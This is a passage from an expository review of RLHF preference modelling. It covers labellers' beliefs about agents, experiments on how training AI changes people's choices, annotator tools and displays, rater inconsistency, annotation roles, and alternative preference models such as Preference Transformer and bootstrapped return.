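In place of the regret model's optimal advantage, Dandekar and colleagues use the advantage under $\pi_b$, the policy that the labeller expects the agent to follow after training:

$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as the labeller imagines, and $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ is the reward to expect if it behaves that way from the start. The belief-based preference model puts these advantages into the usual logistic formula:

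$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right)}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means fewer random errors. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If the labeller imagines a perfect agent, the formula is the regret model. If the labeller imagines an imperfect agent, a move can have a positive advantage, because it can be better than what the labeller expects the agent to do.

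Suppose a delivery van stands at a fork. The long road is always worth 40 points. The shortcut is worth 46 if the van squeezes past a sheep and −50 if it hits it. A labeller compares two clips of a single move, one into the shortcut and one onto the long road. Both clips end before the van gets near the sheep. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the model gives these predictions:

| Chance of hitting the sheep, according to the labeller | Value of the shortcut | Lead over the long road | Chance of preferring the shortcut |
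|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | +6 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 41.2 | +1.2 | 77% |
| 10% | 36.4 | −3.6 | 3% |
| 50% | −2 | −42 | Almost 0% |

The shortcut stops being worthwhile when the chance of a collision passes one in 16. All four labellers agree on what sheep, moves and destinations are worth.

If the van will hit the sheep one time in ten, training it on the label of someone who imagines a perfect driver loses 3.6 points per trip. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the agent's later moves are a risk for the labeller, as a lottery would be, even though the agent chooses them, because the label can affect the move at the fork but not what the van does when it reaches the sheep.

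The pessimist's label can still mislead an algorithm that assumes ordinary regret. The algorithm assumes the labeller had a perfect driver in mind, so it has to use the rewards to explain the preference for the long road. It may infer that extra moves carry no penalty, or that something about the shortcut's surface is bad.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define what labellers should ideally believe about the agent. They start from a fixed set of pairs and consider every possible way of labelling them. The best policy that training could produce from any of these labellings is $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$, and a belief is ideal if it would lead a person to give the labels that produce this policy. Assuming a perfect agent is ideal when labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can learn any policy, but it may not be when there are few labels, the learning algorithm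 is limited or the robot can't turn sharply.

Suppose now that a labeller's estimate of the value of one action in one state is off by $\delta$ points from the ideal belief. The policy trained on this person's labels, $\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}$, then has an expected return $J$ of at least

$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof assumes that every clip shows a single move, that the labels contain no random errors, and that the agent learns to make whichever move the labeller thinks best in each state. A labeller's error therefore matters only if it changes which move looks best, in which case the agent chooses wrongly every time it reaches that state. The wrong move can be at most $\delta$ worse than the right one, since an error of $\delta$ was enough to reverse them. In the worst case the agent is in that state at every step, and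 the discounted losses add up to $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$.

For a van that never hits sheep, the shortcut is worth 46 points. A labeller who expects collisions 5% of the time is off by 4.8 points but still prefers the shortcut, so the van loses nothing. A labeller who expects them 10% of the time is off by 9.6 points and prefers the long road, so the van loses 6 points per trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's limit on the loss is 960 points, because it covers an agent that returns to the same fork forever. A tighter version weights each error by how often the trained agent visits the state. The van reaches the fork once per trip, so the limit falls to about 9.6 points.

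This argument has a gap. A wrong move is at most $\delta$ worse only if the ideal belief gives the moves their correct values, and the definition doesn't require that. Any belief that leads to the best labels counts as ideal, even a false one. A labeller who thinks the perfect van crashes 6% of the time values the shortcut at 40.24 and still chooses it, so this belief is ideal by the definition. A labeller who thinks it crashes 7% of the time values the shortcut at 39.28 and chooses the long road. Their values for the shortcut differ by 0.96 points, but the second labeller makes a choice that is 6 points worse, which is more than the tighter bound allows. Dandekar and colleagues do describe the ideal belief as accurate, and the bound holds if the definition requires accuracy.

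The theorem also treats each state separately. In a neural network, a label about one state can change behaviour in others, and the proof does not cover this.

### Simulated labellers who overrate the agent

To study agents with real limits, Dandekar and colleagues simulated both the agent and the labeller on a seven-by-seven grid. The start and the goal are at two corners on the same side, with two cliff cells between them. Reaching the goal earns 200 points and falling off a cliff loses 200. The quickest route runs right beside the cliffs.

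The researchers made the agent clumsy by replacing a fixed share of its moves with random ones. The simulated labeller assumed a share that was sometimes wrong, and labelled according to the belief-based model. The labels compared stretches taken from 100 random journeys. The researchers then used contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from the labels, without a separate reward function. The table gives the average return.

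| Random moves, according to the labeller | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When 30% or 50% of the moves were random, a labeller who assumed the agent was perfect gave worse results than one with the correct belief. The mistaken labeller's preferences taught the agent to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off. The differences were modest, at 0.4 and 1.1 points, but chance would not easily produce either one.

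Underrating the agent did much more harm. When the agent made no random moves, it lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points if the labeller assumed that it did make them. When 10% of its moves were random, the correct belief did worse than assuming a perfect agent, by 1.47 to 3.11 points. So the most accurate belief isn't always the most useful one, which is a problem for a theory that needs the ideal belief to be accurate. The results are good evidence that a labeller's beliefs about the agent can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that labellers should lower their expectations, unless the agent moves at random very often.

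### A video of a crash

The simulated labellers followed the belief-based model because the researchers programmed them to. To find out whether people's beliefs affect their labels, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to judge a self-driving car in a driving simulator. They assigned everyone at random to one of three groups:

| Group | Video before labelling |
|---|---|
| Safe | The car obeys the traffic laws, avoids obstacles and overtakes a slower car |
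| Unsafe | The car drifts across lanes and crashes into obstacles |
| Control | None |

All three groups read that their answers would help to improve a self-driving car. The people who saw a video also wrote down which skills the car should learn. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving. Both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. In one pair, one car overtakes a slow driver near a bridge and the other stays behind. Overtaking saves time, but only a car that can get back into its lane should try it. Participants rated how strongly they preferred one side and how confident they were, and explained why.

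The analysis covers 46 people per group. One attention check showed a normal drive next to a crash into a guardrail, and another showed a normal drive next to a car running a red light. The researchers removed anyone who didn't strongly prefer the good driving with extreme confidence, which left 146 people, and then dropped eight at random to make the groups equal. They used only answers given with extreme confidence and averaged them for each person, so their tests, unlike those in the delivery game, don't treat one person's labels as independent.

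People who had seen the crash preferred more cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). It means that a random person from the crash group preferred more cautious driving than a random person from the safe-drive group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The control group, which saw no video, did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.229) or the safe-drive group (p = 0.847), so the study doesn't show that either video changes preferences compared with no video.

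The confidence filter is a problem because a video can affect confidence as well as preference. If the crash made people surer of their cautious choices and less sure of their fast ones, their confident answers would look more cautious even if nobody had chosen a different clip. The researchers defend the filter by arguing that low confidence in online studies often means someone is rushing. Repeating the analysis with all the answers would show how much the results depend on the filter.

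It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. As evidence that they did, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the safety of the car's skills as described in participants' written comments, and the unsafe group's comments scored lower. But people who have just watched a crash are likely to write about crashes. The video may have made accidents seem more likely for any driver, or made people care more about avoiding them. Unlike the labellers in the delivery game, who all learned the same points, these participants brought their own views on speed and safety, and a change in those views would look the same as a change in belief about the car. One could check by showing some people the same crash but telling them that a different car was responsible. If their labels shifted just as much, beliefs about this car would not be the cause.

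For real projects, Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the agent's known limitations, or showing them clips of the agent between rounds of labelling. The clips should be a representative sample, since a developer who hid the failures could steer the labels. Early in training, the agent is usually clumsier than it will be at the end, so labellers who take even representative clips as a forecast will be too pessimistic, which was the more harmful mistake in the grid simulation. Nobody has yet trained an agent on labels from people who were shown such clips.

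### Turning down money to train an AI

The labellers in the driving study all knew that their answers would train a car. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested the effect of such knowledge by giving it to only some participants. The participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though they would earn more by accepting any offer above zero.

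In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other 103 people did (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ on higher offers.

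They might have been investing in better offers for themselves, so a second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people.

| Group in the second experiment | People | Unfair offers accepted, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 101 | |
| Training an AI they would meet | 127 | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
| Training an AI only others would meet | 107 | Fewer (p < 0.001) |

The two training groups did not differ significantly from each other. The published test statistics imply that they were about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations below the control group, compared with about 0.4 in the first experiment. They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers this time, mostly because they were less willing to take $4.

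Being fair cost participants little, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or less than one cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift towards fairness across five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. The researchers then invited participants back to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. People who had trained one before still kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

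Merely mentioning the training may not be enough to change how people answer. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but didn't read how this would work, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, but because participants chose whether to read it, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

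People's beliefs about an AI opponent may also matter. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants saw AI as driven by reason and people as driven by emotion, and they played the ultimatum game in a more economically rational way when they thought their opponent was an AI. The 2023 experiments found no such difference between AI and human partners, possibly because participants saw only a plain silhouette of either.

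### The same wants or a new one

Do people who train an AI express the same wants under new circumstances, or do they want something new? Let $F$ be the amount of money someone would give up to avoid accepting an unfair share, and $T$ the amount they would give up to teach the AI to be fair. They accept an unfair offer of $x$ if

$$x > F + T$$

An observer who sees only which offers the person accepts can learn the sum but not its parts. An algorithm that leaves out $T$ will overestimate how much the person minds unfair treatment.

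People kept rejecting low offers after the training stopped. If they had rejected them only for the sake of what the AI would learn, $T$ should have fallen to zero and they should have gone back to accepting them. Either the experience of training had raised $F$, which would be a change in what they want, or they were repeating a habit without thinking about it. We can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

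Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, reversed the AI's role so that it learned to respond to proposals that the participants or other people would make in a later session. A participant interested only in money would accept low offers, because doing so earned money immediately and trained the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition rather than calculation when they train an AI. The rejections are evidence that participants weren't calculating future earnings, but someone deliberately teaching the AI a norm of fairness would also have rejected unfair offers.

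The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives. In WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that the situation may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

These results suggest that telling people what their answers are for may change their reward function. Teaching them a list of points doesn't fully prevent this. A labeller in the delivery game may know that passing close to a sheep carries no penalty and still choose the van that keeps its distance, because that is how they think a machine should learn to drive. A developer might welcome this, since many ask for feedback to find out how people think a machine should behave, and a player's choices about their own money are a poor guide to that. It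 becomes a problem when labellers exaggerate to push the agent, or when the developer mistakes what labellers want to teach the machine for what they would choose for themselves.

The ultimatum game is quite different from labelling, where nobody loses money by choosing the other clip. But the driving study could be extended to separate the possible reasons for a cautious label. After the crash video, some participants could watch a representative sample of good driving by an improved version of the car, and others could learn that their answers would not train anything after all.

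| Reason for choosing the cautious clip | After seeing the improved car | After learning that the answers train nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the car to make mistakes | Less caution | No change |
| Cares more about avoiding crashes | No change | No change |
| Wants to push the car towards caution | Perhaps less caution | Less caution |

The persistence that Treiman, Ho and Kool observed would complicate the last column, because people may keep teaching out of habit. It would be better to tell a separate group from the start that their answers are only for a survey.

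## Information and instructions for people who compare language-model answers

Developers of language models ask people to compare written answers rather than drives, usually two answers to the same prompt. For such pairs, partial return and regret predict the same choices, so teaching labellers to follow one or the other would achieve nothing. Researchers have instead changed what labellers know about the answers and how they appear on screen.

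### One answer as the whole task

The preference models disagree about drives because a clip usually ends while the van still has somewhere to go. An answer to a prompt leaves nothing unfinished if the algorithm treats it as a single move that ends the task. Let $s$ be the prompt and $a$ and $b$ the two answers. Since nothing follows, $Q^*(s,a)$ is simply the reward $r(s,a)$, and the lead of $a$ over $b$ by regret is

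$$[V^*(s)-r(s,b)]-[V^*(s)-r(s,a)] = r(s,a)-r(s,b)$$

Two answers to the same prompt differ by the same amount in regret as in partial return, because the value of the best possible answer, $V^*(s)$, cancels. If the best possible answer is worth 9 points, $a$ is worth 7 and $b$ is worth 5, the regrets are 2 and 4, so both the regret and partial-return models give $a$ an 88% chance of being preferred. The labeller's beliefs about the agent also cancel, because the agent has no later moves to get wrong.

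Knox and colleagues count a language model's whole answer as one move. The model writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time, but the person it is talking to reacts only to the finished text.

The models can also disagree in a longer conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix the dates in a spreadsheet but doesn't say which format they want. The chatbot can guess the format or ask which one they want.

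| | Guesses the format | Asks which format |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this turn (partial return) | 2 | −1 |
| Reward to expect from later turns | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

A labeller who follows partial return prefers the guess 95% of the time. One who follows regret prefers the question 88% of the time.

Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems built them for conversations like this one but trained them as if nothing came after each answer, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If labellers judge by partial return, their labels can't justify that choice, because a label on a single turn contains no information about how much later turns should count. But the chatbot's best action can depend on the discount factor. If all the later reward in the table arrives one turn later, asking is better than guessing only when the discount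 factor is above 0.6.

If labellers judge by regret, the problem disappears, because the algorithm then learns the optimal advantage (0 for asking and −2 for guessing), which already accounts for later turns. The developers' method stays the same, but it is better justified if labellers think ahead.

For long conversations, and for agents that work through a task in many steps, a developer would have to tell labellers whether to judge each turn as if the conversation or task ended there. Luck would also matter, since a coding agent can run a risky command without anything going wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their question wordings on drives, not conversations, and only one wording changed the labels as intended.

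### The same annotators with more information

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled experiment on what labellers know, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They were building reward models, language models that score answers and serve as the learned reward function. They started with one trained on existing comparisons, then asked labellers to judge more pairs under three conditions.

In one condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw notes a language model had written about the pair. The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and a guideline for deciding. In the full protocol, annotators could also use search engines and other language models, but they could not leave the decision to a model. They had to search when a task involved checking facts, and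 they had to get a model to run any code.

| Information for annotators | Reward model's score | Gain over starting model | Gain over conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 | |
| Notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Full protocol, with search and other models | 74.2 | +3.2 | +2.8 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of 1.1 points from the notes and 3.2 from the full protocol, but they measure these against the starting model, which had no new labels. Compared with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation, the gains were 0.7 and 2.8 points.

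The same people worked under all three conditions, comparing different pairs each time so that they couldn't rely on memory. The three sets contained similar mixes of tasks, but when Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set before the experiment, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. That is nearly as much as the notes added, so the notes may have made no difference. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained by differences between the sets, although practice could have contributed if annotators used the tools last.

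The score averages several benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. Some use maths, code or general-knowledge questions that have a correct answer. Annotators who look up facts and run code produce labels that help on such questions, so the gain might be smaller for qualities like tact.

Some of the gain may also come from machine labels. In the full method, language models label additional pairs using the human labels as examples, so better human labels can improve the machine labels too. In a separate comparison, language models that labelled without human examples raised the score by only 0.1 points. This suggests annotators with tools did more than repeat a model's output.

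The experiment doesn't test whether annotators conform to a preference model, because nobody knows their reward functions. Even if those were known, the preference models would make the same predictions for single answers. The tools changed what annotators knew about the answers. For example, someone who values working code will switch answers after learning that the program they preferred crashes, but they still want the same thing and judge by the same rule. The equivalent in the delivery game would be telling a labeller who had missed a collision that the van hit a sheep.

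A guideline written by a language model tells annotators what counts as a good answer, so it can replace their own standard with the model's. If their labels then improve on a benchmark, this may simply be because the model's standard is closer to the benchmark's than their own.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Labellers can also miss information already on the screen, especially when they compare two long texts. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, designed a display to help with this. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and the display fades claims that have little to do with the prompt and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), labellers can also hide the claims and read the full text.

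In an online study with 160 people, accuracy was 4.7% higher with this display than with ordinary text (p < 0.05). When people were uncertain, it was 6.4% higher (p < 0.01). Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. A smaller study with 36 people suggested that ranking the claims by relevance helped people focus and the lines made comparing easier.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the votes in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Those votes are a weak standard. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared answers and agreed with the existing votes only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's researchers and annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time. The display may have helped people notice important facts, or it may have drawn their attention to whatever the earlier voters noticed.

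Shi and colleagues say the display suits comparisons of factual and practical answers, but not judgements of tone, style or coherence, which are hard to make from a list of claims. The display also relies on a language model to decide which claims are relevant. If the model fades an important claim, many labellers will overlook it, and collecting more labels won't correct the error.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) instead tested the format in which annotators give their judgments. Three groups of five annotators received the same two hours of training and practised on 100 examples with feedback. One group chose an answer, another used a five-point scale, and the third recorded support, opposition and hesitation separately, using a format based on fuzzy sets. Agreement was 17.9% higher in the fuzzy-set group than in the group that chose an answer,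 and the work took 15.7% less time. With only five people per group, one careless annotator could account for a difference of this size. Higher agreement also doesn't mean the labels are more accurate. Because every group received the same training, the study didn't measure its effect.

### RLHF as a survey

Better displays and tools help only if people have a judgement to express, which survey researchers don't take for granted. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements. They argue that it is also a form of content moderation, because it determines what a model may say. They read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and found that current practice falls short of survey standards. The problems include how the population that the raters represent is defined and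 construct validity, which means that a question measures what the researcher wants to know.

A survey researcher tries not to influence the answer, while a moderator has to explain which answer is acceptable. Suppose raters read in their instructions that a good chatbot doesn't give political opinions, and then choose the answer in which the chatbot declines to give one. Their labels show that they understood the instructions, but not that they or anyone else would prefer such a chatbot. The instructions supply the reward function, as the list of points does in the delivery game.

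A developer may have good reasons to use instructions to shape which answers raters prefer, but calling the result "human preferences" would then be misleading. An outsider who can't read the instructions can't tell how much of the result came from the raters. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs much more transparency.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for evidence that raters lack stable preferences. In both datasets, people give scores on a 100-point scale. When the same person had rated two very similar items, the researchers counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 such cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

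In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, the person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. One rater gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The person has no opinion, as with the greeting |
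| Constructed preference | 14 | The person forms a view on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The person probably misread the answer or misunderstood the task |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The person has a real view that is still forming |

These numbers describe only answers that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that more than half of all RLHF labels are empty.

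In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. This figure of 16.7% comes from 281 observations but only three pairs of prompts, so a few unusual wordings could have changed it a lot.

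Scores on a scale may also be less stable than comparisons. Someone in a generous mood may give every answer 20 extra points. This makes their scores inconsistent from day to day, but it cancels out when they choose between two answers. To find out how stable comparisons are, a developer would have to show people the same pair twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, which they interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. The scale alone could produce part of this difference. Someone who rates everything 100 can never be inconsistent, and random answers will average about 50. If careful raters score most prompts above 50, random answers will lower the average even if nobody is being permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve reward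 models.

Wu tested more directly how well people know their own choices. Participants chose between two AI answers, then had to explain their choice on a new page. In four trials per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

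This result shows that a written explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer, so a developer can't rely on explanations alone to check whether labellers followed an instruction. It doesn't show that the participants' original choices were arbitrary. A person can have a good reason for choosing a text and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts it was, and some participants who didn't report the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

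In another experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when they came from the pairs with the smallest difference in score than from those with the largest. Wu concludes that unstable preferences are especially harmful, because people are least sure about close pairs. The experiment probably exaggerates this harm, because Wu reversed every label in the group, as if people consistently preferred the worse answer. An undecided person picks each answer about half the time.

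Averages can be stable even when individual answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in AI answers, both with and without a label marking the advertisement. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the preferences estimated from each half agreed closely (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it). This is reassuring for a developer who needs only the average, but averages would also be stable if everyone reacted to the same irrelevant cue, such as answer length.

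These studies support letting people say they have no preference, repeating some pairs, and asking the same question in different words. This is best done before teaching labellers a rule, because labellers told to choose the shorter answer will label a pair of greetings consistently even if they don't care which one the chatbot uses.

If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, repeating questions won't reveal the difference, since each may apply their own meaning consistently. The developer can define the word, but must then decide whose meaning to use.

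### Whose judgement the label records

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers need to be clear about the role of annotators. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The table gives Coyne's examples of suitable questions and applies the distinction to the kinds of help a developer might offer.

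| Role | Example of a question | Suitable help | Unsuitable help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | Rules, worked examples and corrections | Encouragement to use one's own standard |
| Give evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Search engines and other tools | Pressure to agree with the designers |
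| Give evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | A clear definition of the community | The designers' answers as a model |
| Exercise authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Facts about the likely consequences | Corrections towards an approved answer |

The annotators' role also determines how to check their labels. Comparing them with the designers' own labels makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement. If they represent the public, this comparison wrongly treats every disagreement with the designers as a mistake. Agreement among annotators is a reasonable check on questions of fact, but a representative group should disagree when the public does.

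Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured selecting annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they also told annotators to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. One annotator might apply the company's standard, another their own and a third the public's. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it may partly explain why annotators often disagree. This is plausible, and a developer could test it by giving three groups the same answers and each group a different question from the table.

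Labellers in the delivery game extend the designers' judgement. The researchers supply the points and the rule, so it makes sense for them to correct wrong labels. The full Skywork protocol mixes two roles, because annotators use a search engine to give evidence about facts but follow guidelines under which they extend a language model's judgement. Coyne thinks annotators should usually have authority on political questions, and having them practise until they all give the approved answer would remove the reason for asking the public. Wording that gives people authority also reminds them that their answers will shape the AI, and in the ultimatum game knowing this changed how people answered.

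Since one answer can raise questions of fact, tone and politics at once, Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with different annotators and instructions where necessary. Experts could check a medical claim, the company could decide on the tone, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should discuss an election. The developer would still have to combine these labels into one reward, even when an answer is correct but rude. Coyne acknowledges that someone has to decide how much each label counts, and that the developer must again choose whether annotators should do so as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence or with authority of their own.

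## Should the person fit the model, or the model fit the person?

Displays, lessons and new questions change how labellers give preferences and keep the preference model fixed. Researchers more often look for a preference model that describes people better. A good enough model would remove the need to teach labellers a rule.

### Moments that count more than others

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question two of the assumptions behind partial return. One is that the reward for a moment depends only on what is happening then. But someone who wants a robot to do a double backflip also has to remember how many turns it has already made. The other is that all moments in a clip count equally. But people pay special attention to striking moments, so a fall may outweigh several seconds of good walking.

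Their preference model scores a segment of $H$ steps by a weighted sum:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, and the weights add up to 1. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, learns both from the labels, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. Suppose a robot earns 2, 2, −6 and 2 in four steps, where the −6 is a fall. With equal weights the clip scores 0, so the model predicts that people will like it as much as a clip in which nothing happens. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the clip scores −3.6, and the predicted chance that people prefer it to the other clip drops from 50% to 3%.

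Kim and colleagues trained simulated robots on 100 to 1,000 human labels per task. In the table's first two rows, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The last row gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Benchmark's own reward | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
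| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The researchers made these labels themselves, following written rules rather than judging in their own way. In the maze, they had to mark down a robot that had fallen over, even if it was closer to the goal than the other one. A rule like this makes one event outweigh everything else in the clip, and unequal weights can represent that.

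Kim and colleagues also tried labels from a program that added up the benchmark's rewards with equal weights. In the maze, Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, against 26.3 and 39.0 for the simpler models, so a large part of its advantage there can't come from describing people better. For hopping and walking, it was clearly ahead only with human labels, which is better evidence that it captured something about how the labellers judged.

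The weights also have a drawback. Because they add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward raises every clip's score by that constant, regardless of length. Pairs in which one clip ends early helped partial return in the delivery game, but with these weights they would not show whether moving is good or bad in itself.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from expert demonstrations. Those weights reflect what mattered to the expert's success, which may not be what the labeller noticed.

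### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, deal with a different problem, which is that people may be wrong about what happens after the clip. Their statistic, the bootstrapped return, adds the labeller's own estimate of the future to the partial return:

$$f(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V(s_{\text{last}})$$

This resembles the change in expected return, except that $V$ doesn't have to be correct. Suppose a robot should reach a treasure on the right of a grid, but a labeller wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An algorithm that assumes regret and is given the real grid will infer that there is something valuable on the left. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the same label to a high $V$ at the left edge, without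 assigning extra reward there.

The algorithm has to learn both $r$ and $V$ from the labels. It can separate them because $V$ cancels when two clips end in the same place. If one van reaches a cell over brick and another reaches it over plain road, the label depends only on the road surface. Once the algorithm has learned the rewards, it can infer what the labeller expects to happen next from pairs that end in different places.

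Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works whatever the person believes, under certain conditions. The main ones are that some reward function describes what the person wants in the long run, that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that this imagined future settles into the same long-run pattern wherever the clip ends. Then any reward function that, together with some $V$, fits all the person's preferences between clips will rank long-run futures as the person does.

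Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated labellers with the same goal, one of whom believed that a 5 × 5 grid wrapped around. The algorithm learned the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 labels from each to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 labels a person, as in the delivery game, that would take 300 people for a grid of 25 cells. They had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same state. The algorithm learned faster from only such pairs, but a developer can't always arrange them.

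The model also works if people ignore the future, because the algorithm can set $V$ to 0 everywhere and still learn the right rewards. But if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, the algorithm fails, and so do algorithms that assume partial return or regret. In that case, an agent can't safely treat regret-based numbers as rewards, although Knox and colleagues found that doing so often works when labellers understand the task.

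Mixing up a person's goals and beliefs can lead to misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learned reward function slightly confuses what a person wants for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. An agent that maximizes this reward performs poorly on the person's real goals.

### Disagreement about the imagined future

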